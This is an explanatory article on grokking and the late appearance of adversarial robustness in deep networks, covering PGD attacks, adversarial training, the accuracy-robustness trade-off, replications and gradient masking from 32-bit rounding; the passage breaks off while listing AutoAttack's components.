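# Grokking and the late appearance of adversarial robustness in deep networks

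## Grokking and adversarial examples: the background

Grokking is a marked improvement in a neural network's performance on unseen inputs long after the network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic tables and named the effect in *Grokking*. This original form, in which accuracy on ordinary test data rises late, is also called delayed generalisation. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, described a second form, delayed robustness, in which a network trained in the ordinary way begins late in training to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Earlier work had given good reasons to think that ordinary training does not produce this robustness.

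### Classifiers, loss and interpolation

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image or three per pixel for a colour image, and the classes might be the ten digits. A neural network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

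Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. Most classification experiments use the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss never quite reaches zero, because the probability never quite reaches one. Training can therefore keep changing the weights, and with them the network's behavior, after every answer is already correct.

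An optimisation step is one update of the weights, in which the training program computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights a little in a direction that lowers the loss. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy (or validation accuracy) is the same share on examples held back from training. A network interpolates its training data when its training accuracy reaches 100%. If it still does badly on unseen data then, it has only memorised the training examples.

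In most large-scale work, the test curve closely follows the training curve, and practitioners often stop training once the test curve flattens. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that grokking casts doubt on this habit, since the network might have reached a better solution with more training.

### The first report of grokking

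Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of binary operations, of the form a ∘ b = c. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which x/y is the whole number c from 0 to 96 for which c × y leaves remainder x when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98 leaves remainder 1. A random half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations formed the training set, and the other half formed the validation set. The network received each number as a separate abstract symbol, with no information about the numbers' order or size. They compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the solver fills in the blanks from the pattern of the existing entries.

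The network was a small transformer, the architecture also used in large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training half in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps. Accuracy on the other half, used for validation, showed very little improvement until 100,000 steps and matched training accuracy only at close to a million. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, which would have looked like worsening overfitting to anyone watching it during that period.

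To make the delay dramatic, the experimenters raised their usual budget of 100,000 steps to a million for this run and left out weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and had helped generalisation considerably in their other runs. The delay was also typical of training sets barely large enough to allow generalisation; with more data, the two curves were closer together. The network never generalised within the budget on some tables, including the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where even training on 95% of the table was not enough.

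Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends beyond such tables. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that delayed generalisation appears mostly in small algorithmic datasets, that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed, and that researchers who produced it on images or text did so by starting with weights much larger than usual. That objection would not apply in the same way to delayed robustness, if it is real, because Humayun and colleagues report it for image networks with standard initial weights.

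### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a network misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy changed how the image network GoogLeNet classified a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. A maxout network, which has a different design, misclassified 89.4% of the examples made by the same method, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

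Researchers define a "small" perturbation by choosing a way to measure its size and a maximum size, the radius ε. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input coordinate. With a radius of 8/255, an attacker may change every pixel of an image, but each by no more than 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. That radius is standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A radius of 0.3 is common for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1.

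*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the probability that a classifier gives the right answer at every point within a given radius of an input. Experimenters can't test every point, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss errors, the result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and the radius used to measure it.

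The attack in most of the experiments on delayed robustness is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard choice. It uses the gradient of the loss in an unusual way. In training, the weights change and the inputs stay fixed. In an attack the weights stay fixed and the input changes, in the direction that raises the loss:

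xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point x₀ within the radius ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input coordinate, and keep only its sign.
3. Move each coordinate by the step size α in the direction of that sign.
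4. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, and check whether the network's answer is now wrong.

For example, an attack with a radius of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01 might start a pixel whose original value is 0.50 at 0.51. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.52 and then 0.53. The next step would move it to 0.54, which is outside the radius, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack from 2014, takes a single step of size ε from the original input, with no random start.

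Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly all alike. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Using more steps and starts still made the attack somewhat stronger. On one of their MNIST networks, at a radius of 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2% under 40 steps from one start to 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts.

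### Adversarial training

That network owed its resistance to special training. The same design, trained in the ordinary way, classified 99.2% of clean MNIST test images correctly and only 6.4% after the fast gradient sign attack. The usual way to obtain robustness is adversarial training, which replaces the training images by attacked versions of themselves. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

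minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ ranges over the permitted perturbations. For each batch, PGD searches for a perturbation with a high loss, and the optimisation step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The attack has to start afresh for every batch, because the weights have changed in the meantime.

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but it lowers their accuracy on clean images and takes much more computation. A wide network that reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training reached 87.3% after adversarial training, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.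 Their best network trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that succeeds if any one of them does. They estimate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling. Human accuracy is roughly the same, since some attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

### The smallest perturbation that changes the answer

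For one simple kind of classifier, robustness needs no attack at all, because a formula gives it exactly. Suppose there are two classes and both scores are affine functions of the input, that is, weighted sums of the coordinates plus a constant. The gap between the correct score and the wrong one is then affine too:

g(x) = w · x + b

The vector w is the gradient of the gap, and its entry wᵢ is the amount by which the gap changes per unit of change in coordinate i. The classifier is right as long as g(x) is positive. A perturbation δ changes the gap by w · δ, which is the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker does most damage by moving every coordinate the full distance ε against the sign of its own wᵢ. Each coordinate then lowers the gap by ε|wᵢ|, and the total loss is ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of w, and *Provable tradeoffs in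 adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses the same identity in its proofs. The answer flips once the loss exceeds the gap, so the smallest radius at which an attacker can succeed is

ε* = g(x) / ‖w‖₁

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the gap is 1 and the gradient at each pixel has size 0.01, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 7.84 and ε* is 1/7.84, or about 0.128. The image is safe at a radius of 0.1, where the gap falls only to 0.216, but not at the customary radius of 0.3, which is larger than ε*.

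In this example, changing a single pixel by 0.128 lowers the gap by little more than a thousandth, but 784 such changes add up because their effects all point the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the gap by about 0.036. With more inputs, a smaller change to each is enough to close the gap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with the same gap and the same gradient per value, its flip distance would be only 0.033, just above the standard radius of 8/255. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained adversarial examples by this accumulation, and argued that neural networks behave too linearly to avoid it.

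The formula also implies that a classifier can become more robust through a larger gap or a smaller gradient. Only the ratio of the gap to the gradient matters. Multiplying both scores by ten makes the classifier look far more confident, but it also multiplies both the gap and the gradient by ten, so ε* stays the same. With more than two classes, ε* is the smallest of the values calculated for each wrong class; *DeepFool* (2015) does this for Euclidean distance.

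Many common deep networks are affine only piece by piece, with a different w in each piece, so the formula is exact only if the answer flips before the perturbation leaves the input's piece. Often the perturbation leaves that piece first. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many pieces. For real networks, ε* is therefore a local estimate, and an attack such as PGD is still necessary.

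### Why late robustness was not expected

Humayun and colleagues say that generalisation does not guarantee robustness, and that earlier papers had shown a conflict between the two. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), one of those papers, compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that networks with higher test accuracy were generally less robust.

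Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this conflict may be inherent in the data. They used an artificial problem with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature of the input equals the label 95% of the time. A large number d of weaker features each have variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these weak features is nearly useless, but their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from η times the label to −η times the label, and the classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that used it alone would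 be right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

They use this to prove that on such data any classifier with an error rate of e on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, regardless of the amount of training data. A second theorem is more directly relevant to late robustness. For a linear classifier on nearly the same data, the minimum of the ordinary loss has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while the minimum of the adversarial loss has a clean and robust accuracy of 95%. Ordinary training that reached its minimum on this problem would produce the fragile classifier, so training for longer would not make it robust.

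Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) examined whether photographs resemble this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They held that image datasets contain many non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well on unseen data but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the normal, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. When all images from the same original class were instead given the same wrong label, so that their visible content consistently predicted the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations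 must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

If that is right, ordinary training does nothing to discourage the fragile features, because they lower the loss as well as any others. But in the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can produce a robust network, at least when the data contain few fragile features. They built a training set from which they removed, as far as they could, everything except the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave a network with substantial robust accuracy.

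The debate remains unsettled. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the 0.062 at which two balls of the standard radius would touch. They proved that whenever classes are separated like this, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and concluded that the trade-off is "not inherent" but a product of current methods. This is a strong reply to the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap, but the proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account of Ilyas and colleagues, questioning whether non-robust features remain useful outside the kind of training in which they were found.

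Robust networks still lose clean accuracy in practice. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones had between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less clean accuracy on average, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary network on clean images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites the papers of Tsipras and Ilyas to explain the trade-off. However, Bunzel's robust networks had all gone through adversarial training, so his figures measure the accuracy lost when robustness is imposed. They don't show whether ordinary training, continued for long enough, might also produce some robustness.

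## Robustness that appears late in training: the experiments

Power and colleagues looked for late improvement on ordinary held-out examples. Humayun and colleagues asked whether a network whose test accuracy has settled might still be improving on other unseen inputs, and they used adversarial versions of the test data to find out. In several networks with ordinary initial weights, accuracy on the adversarial inputs began to rise only long after test accuracy had levelled off.

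### Three times in one training run

Three times in a run define the effect:

- t_train, the step at which training accuracy levels off, usually at or near 100%
- t_test, the step at which test accuracy levels off
- t_rob, the step at which robust accuracy, under a stated attack and at a stated radius, begins its main rise

Delayed generalisation is a long gap between t_train and t_test, and delayed robustness is a long gap between t_train and t_rob in a network that never trains on adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues use "delayed robustness" whether robustness comes long after interpolation, long after generalisation, or both. They don't specify how many steps count as long.

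Suppose networks A and B both fit their training data by step 1,000. In network A, test accuracy levels off at step 1,500 and robust accuracy rises at step 20,000. In network B, both rise at step 20,000. Network A is much better evidence that robustness can be delayed separately from generalisation. Robust accuracy can't exceed test accuracy, because an image counts as robustly classified only if the network also classifies the unperturbed image correctly. Network B therefore couldn't have been robust before step 20,000, and its late generalisation is enough to explain its late robustness. Late generalisation doesn't explain the delay in network A, whose test accuracy was already high enough to allow robustness from step 1,500.

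Robust accuracy also differs from test accuracy in that its inputs keep changing. The test images stay the same, but Humayun and colleagues computed new adversarial examples after each training step by attacking the network's current weights. The network therefore can't have achieved its robust accuracy by learning a fixed list of perturbations, though the attack may merely work badly on the later weights.

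### The image experiments

The main experiments share most of their settings. They use the optimiser Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The networks have no batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's signal using its average and spread over the current batch, because adding it removed or greatly delayed the effect. Weight decay is zero except in the fully connected MNIST networks, where it is 0.01.

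The attack is PGD in the ℓ∞ norm with a step size of 0.0156, or about 4/255, at radii of 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. It takes 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The smallest radius is close to the standard 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the largest is more than six times that. Ten steps of 0.0156 move a pixel by at most 0.156, which is less than the two largest radii, so the attack could not always reach the full radius on colour photographs.

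The simplest experiment used a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons each and ReLU activations, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The network trained on only 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 200, so one pass through the data took five optimisation steps. Robust accuracy began to rise at about step 10,000, after roughly 2,000 passes. The run lasted 100,000 steps, or 20,000 passes.

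Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer network in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output, on CIFAR-10. They used a narrow version with 16 filters, compared with up to 64 elsewhere in their work. Robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost equalled test accuracy by step 200,000.

If the measurement is right, ordinary training nearly closed the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which adversarial training leaves open. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison was adversarially trained, and its robust accuracy was still 18 percentage points below its clean accuracy. A small gap doesn't imply high robust accuracy, though, since a narrow network without batch normalisation may have only moderate test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues plot their robust accuracies as curves and give no table of values, so they document the timing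 of the rise better than its height.

They report the same late rise in three more image experiments. Two used a convolutional network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The third trained a ResNet18, standard except that it had no batch normalisation, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In all three, as with network A, test accuracy settles before this rise.

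### Text, and initial weights that are too large

Humayun and colleagues also trained a GPT, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads, to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. An attacker can't change a character by a small amount, so PGD perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent characters in the network. At a radius of 0.03, robust accuracy again rose late in training.

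This result is harder to interpret than the image results. No one could type the perturbed inputs. The network also learns the embeddings during training, so they have no fixed scale, unlike pixel brightness. If they grow, a perturbation of 0.03 becomes smaller relative to them, and robust accuracy might rise for that reason alone.

In another set of runs, Humayun and colleagues induced delayed generalisation by multiplying all the initial weights of the four-layer MNIST network by eight, following a 2022 recipe by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark. If such a network has no biases (constants added at each layer), each layer scales the signal by an extra factor of eight, so the final scores are 8⁴ = 4,096 times larger. This changes how training proceeds, but not the network's initial answers or their robustness, because all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun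 and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that attributes delayed generalisation to a transition in training: the network at first learns almost as a linear model would, and only later learns new features of the data.

In these runs, test accuracy and robust accuracy both rose late, as in network B, so these runs add little evidence for a separate effect. Robust accuracy also rose and fell periodically, and the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another, became sharper at each peak. A curve like this has no single t_rob, and a measurement at one late step could fall on a peak or in a trough.

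Walker and colleagues used an artificial problem to separate more clearly the times at which a network memorises its training data, generalises and becomes robust. Each input has 40,000 coordinates. The first two are +1 or −1, and the label is their product. The remaining 39,998 are +0.05 or −0.05 at random, independent of the label. Together these small values form a vector of length 10, compared with about 1.4 for the two informative coordinates. A network can therefore tell the 400 training examples apart by their noise and memorise them. It must use the informative pair to generalise, and it must also stop responding to the noise to be robust.

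A two-layer network with 2,048 hidden neurons, trained for 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.1, first memorised the examples, then generalised, and later became resistant to random noise in the irrelevant coordinates. This order makes sense, because a network can rely on the two informative coordinates enough to get most unseen examples right while noise still influences its score. Random changes largely cancel one another, so this test was much milder than an adversarial attack.

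### Replications and a failure

The most extensive replication comes from a separate group at Cambridge and Oxford. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found late rises in robust accuracy in a fully connected network with residual connections, a ResNet18, a small GPT and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used AutoAttack, which is a harder test than PGD alone. The radii, however, were mostly much smaller:

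| Data | Humayun and colleagues, PGD | Fahradyan and colleagues, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected network, 0.03 to 0.20 | Residual fully connected network, 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network and ResNet18, 0.03 to 0.20 | ResNet18 and vision transformer, 0.0025 |
| Imagenette | ResNet18, 0.03 to 0.20 | Vision transformer, 0.0025 |
| Shakespeare text | GPT, 0.03 in embedding space | GPT, 0.01 in embedding space |

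A radius of 0.0025 is less than a twelfth of the standard CIFAR-10 radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is about 0.64 of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. These experiments support the claim that robust accuracy rises late, but they don't show that ordinary training produces robustness at the radii researchers normally use, let alone robust accuracy close to test accuracy.

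The replication also stays close to the original settings. Fahradyan and colleagues used Adam throughout, followed the original choices of weight decay, and left batch normalisation out of their ResNet18 because of its reported effect. They did test a wider range of designs. Their transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales signals within each example instead of across the batch, and the late rise still occurred. They also examined the Pythia language models, in which the rise came relatively earlier in training.

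Patel and Montúfar (2024), also working independently, ran similar experiments in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* while developing a theory of how a network divides up its input space. Their contribution is mainly theoretical, and Fahradyan and colleagues provide the broader experimental support.

The clearest failure comes from Walker and colleagues, a group that includes all three people who wrote the original paper. They trained a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps. With batches of 256, that is 9,000 passes through the data. When weight decay was the only regularisation, accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255 fell as training went on. The same design became more robust when the loss included a penalty on the size of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect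 to the inputs), but that is no longer ordinary training.

The setup differed from that of the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. The network had no biases, the weight decay was 0.001 instead of zero, and the loss was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the scores and their target values. The training set was also very small, and Humayun and colleagues had found on MNIST that smaller training sets postpone the effect, so a longer run might have produced a late recovery. Still, the radius was only about half the smallest in the original experiments, which should have made robustness easier to find, and a network that was going to become robust probably would not lose robustness for thousands of passes first. The result means at least that training an image network for a long time without batch normalisation isn't enough by itself to make it robust.

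### How general the effect is

The evidence does not support the word "always" in the title *Deep Networks Always Grok*. Humayun and colleagues report that batch normalisation removes the effect or greatly delays it, and they write that almost all high-performing networks use batch normalisation. This is true of standard ResNets but overstated for transformers, which usually use layer normalisation. All their main experiments used Adam, and they leave stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method, to future work. Walker and colleagues showed on an artificial problem that resistance to noise can appear late in training without Adam, but they did not show the same for resistance to attacks.

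In the paper itself, Humayun and colleagues also make a narrower claim. They say that when the boundaries between a network's linear regions move away from the data late in training, this always leads to delayed generalisation or delayed robustness. On that reading, a network whose boundaries never move this way is not a counterexample.

A finite experiment can show how unreliable grokking is within a realistic number of steps, though it can't refute the claim that every network would grok eventually. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) tested delayed generalisation with five random starting points for each design. Four of the five two-layer networks grokked, after an average delay of 72,000 steps, and one of them did so only at step 212,000. None of the four-layer networks without residual connections grokked within the training budget. Three of the five eight-layer networks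 did, with the help of residual connections and layer normalisation, and the other two had still not grokked after 400,000 steps. The random starting point alone could decide the outcome, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a design groks. It would be useful to repeat delayed-robustness experiments in the same way, especially on CIFAR-10, where the published results conflict.

Jeffares and van der Schaar class grokking as an edge case, a surprising effect that researchers can isolate and study but that has no practical importance for training leading models. They still consider edge cases useful for testing general theories of how networks learn, but they see little value in an explanation that fits only the edge case. To illustrate, they round a network's weights, count those that are prime numbers, and show that the count follows test accuracy through a grokking run. The correlation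 is real, but no one could use it to train a better network. By the same standard, any quantity that happens to change when robustness rises should also predict something about networks outside the original experiments.

The image experiments address part of this criticism, since the late rise on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette did not depend on inflated initial weights. Walker and colleagues also take a broader view of delayed generalisation, citing work on natural language as well as images. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that adversarial robustness can keep improving after validation performance has levelled off, citing Prieto and colleagues (2025). The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether robustness improves late in networks that people actually use.

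The experiments are less convincing on whether longer training is a practical way to make networks robust. Few practitioners would pass 1,000 images through a network 20,000 times, or remove batch normalisation from a ResNet and then keep training it long after its test accuracy had settled. Humayun and colleagues suggest that longer training may lead to more robust networks, and mention the carbon emissions this could cause. The gain would have to be large at ordinary radii to justify the extra computation and emissions, but the replication with AutoAttack used much smaller radii on photographs.

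Jeffares and van der Schaar also repeat a warning from earlier work that the sudden jump in grokking often comes from the choice of measure, since plots of the loss look less dramatic than plots of accuracy. Robust accuracy is particularly prone to this problem because it counts each image as either right or wrong at a fixed radius. Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer grows steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 over 40,000 steps, at about the same rate for most images. At a radius of 0.03, robust accuracy would stay near zero until about step 20,000 and then jump, although nothing sudden had happened inside the network. The jump would come at about step 10,000 for a radius of 0.02 and step 30,000 for a radius of 0.04. Curves at several radii, like those of Humayun and colleagues, can help distinguish steady growth, which produces staggered jumps like these, from an abrupt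 change, which makes the curves jump at nearly the same time. If the growth is steady, the late robustness may still be real, but the length of the delay depends on the chosen radius.

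## Whether the attacks measure real robustness

Robust accuracy can rise late in training because the network has changed so that small perturbations no longer alter its answers, or because the attack no longer finds the perturbations that would. Both produce the same curve. An attack usually has to get weaker during training to produce a false rise, since one that is equally weak throughout inflates the early and late measurements alike. PGD is liable to weaken in this way when it uses the cross-entropy loss.

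### Gradient masking

Researchers speak of gradient masking when a network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction, although adversarial examples lie within the permitted radius. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one common form of it to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input:

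∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i

Here z_y is the score of the correct class and p_y its probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes i. As the network becomes more confident, p_y approaches 1 and every p_i approaches 0, so the gradient shrinks. With two classes, both coefficients are close to e^(−gap) when the gap between the scores is large, so each extra unit of gap makes the gradient about 2.7 times smaller. This can happen without any change in robustness. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the decision boundary where it was, and the network just as fragile, but it can make the gradient too small to compute.

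Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with very large scores. Under PGD at a radius of 0.031, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack barely lowered accuracy. When they divided the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's answers, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. On the original scores, even an improved version of PGD lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while attacks that avoid the cross-entropy loss lowered it to about 41%.

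Long training can cause the same problem. After a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by widening the gaps between its scores. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) tracked these gaps in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, using its own version of the loss, corrected for rounding errors. The gaps levelled off near 18 with strong weight decay and Adam's epsilon at its default of 10⁻⁸, but kept growing without weight decay. Humayun and colleagues trained on photographs without weight decay, in some experiments for hundreds of thousands of steps.

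### What 32-bit arithmetic does to the attack

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small entries don't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds part of the gradient to zero. An entry of 10⁻²⁰ moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1.

In the usual 32-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, and adding less than half of that difference to 1 still gives 1. Standard software computes the probability of the correct class as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the lead of the correct score over the wrong scores combined. With two classes, m is the gap between the two scores. Once m exceeds 16.6, e^(−m) is too small to change the 1, so the computed probability is exactly 1 and the correct-class coefficient is exactly 0. The wrong-class coefficients stay nonzero until m is much larger, because the program never adds them to 1. Barron and colleagues put their limit at about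 88, where e^(−m) falls below the smallest number that the format can hold at full precision. Some hardware also keeps smaller numbers at reduced precision, which raises the limit to about 103.

For two classes, the coefficients that the program computes are as follows:

| Gap between the scores | Correct-class coefficient | Wrong-class coefficient | Consequence for PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Correct direction |
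| 17 | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Ignores the correct class |
| 80 | 0 | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ | Ignores the correct class |
| 105 | 0 | 0 | No movement |

With ten classes and all nine wrong scores equally far below the correct one, the correct-class coefficient becomes zero at a gap of 18.8 instead of 16.6, because the contributions of the nine wrong classes add up.

Losing the correct-class coefficient can make the attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the correct score at a rate of 0.5 and the wrong score at a rate of 0.2. Brightening then widens the gap, so an attacker should darken the pixel. The exact gradient is proportional to −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so PGD darkens it. Without the correct-class term, the gradient is proportional to +0.2, so PGD brightens the pixel and widens the gap. If the two scores respond in opposite directions, the sign is still right.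 The attack may therefore make some progress at gaps between 17 and 88, and if it brings the gap below 16.6, it recovers the exact direction.

When all the coefficients are zero, PGD never leaves its starting point. The measured "robust accuracy" is then only the accuracy under random noise, or the clean accuracy if the attack starts from the original image. The problem starts at a smaller lead when precision is lower. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, the correct-class coefficient becomes zero at a lead of about 5.5, when the network is 99.6% confident. In 64-bit arithmetic, it stays nonzero up to a lead of 36.7.

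Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, also identify underflow and rounding as major reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. They divide the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the loss, then multiply them by a factor chosen to minimise the error. The attack treats the divisor as a fixed number, so the division changes the scale of the calculation without adding a gradient of its own. A researcher could run this attack on saved copies of a network from different stages of training. If the late rise in robustness disappeared, masking would explain it.

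Masking is a less likely explanation for the fully connected MNIST networks. Fahradyan and colleagues followed the original set-up and trained theirs with the squared error, which penalises a score for overshooting its target. If the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, the correct score on a perfectly fitted image is only 1 above the others. The probability of the correct class is then only 0.23, so a cross-entropy attack has no rounding problem. An attack that used the squared error could still go wrong near a perfect fit. If the correct score were 1.01, for example, the attack would increase the loss fastest by pushing that score further up.

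The CIFAR-10 and Imagenette networks are the doubtful cases because they were trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Humayun and colleagues don't report the size of the score gaps in these networks, so it is unknown whether the gaps were large enough to make PGD unreliable.

### A late rise without real robustness

Two years before the paper on delayed robustness, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) published a very similar curve in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* and explained it by vanishing gradients. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with Adam and the cross-entropy loss. They used no defence and trained for up to 30,000 passes through the data, which is several million steps at common batch sizes. The small network had 88.97% accuracy on clean images and 83.72% under a 20-step PGD attack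 at the standard radius of 8/255. The ResNet-18 had 83.85% and 68.75%.

At face value, the small network is more robust than the best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, which reached 75.28%. Yang, Sun and colleagues make the narrower claim that attacks based on cross-entropy fail because the gradient vanishes. They concluded this after finding that the score for the correct class was far above the others and that most of the wrong scores were far below zero. They call this state "super-fitting" and recommend it as a defence against cross-entropy attacks. They also list AutoAttack among the few attacks that use other losses.

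To reach the same state sooner, they also added a term to the loss that pushes down the highest wrong score. The small network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 89.05%, and exactly 89.05% under both the fast gradient sign method and a 20-step iterative attack. The ResNet-18 had 83.87% in all three tests. Even a truly robust network would very likely lose at least one test image under attack. A zero gradient would produce identical accuracies, because both attacks start from the original image without random noise and would return it unchanged.

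This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Humayun and colleagues' experiments. Their runs were much shorter, and they saw no late rise with batch normalisation, which the small network had. But it does mean that a late rise under PGD with cross-entropy is not enough to establish robustness, even if it nearly reaches clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result in which robust accuracy almost equals test accuracy most needs testing with a different kind of attack.

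### How AutoAttack avoids the problem

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to catch this kind of failure without any manual tuning. Its four parts are:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best point so far.
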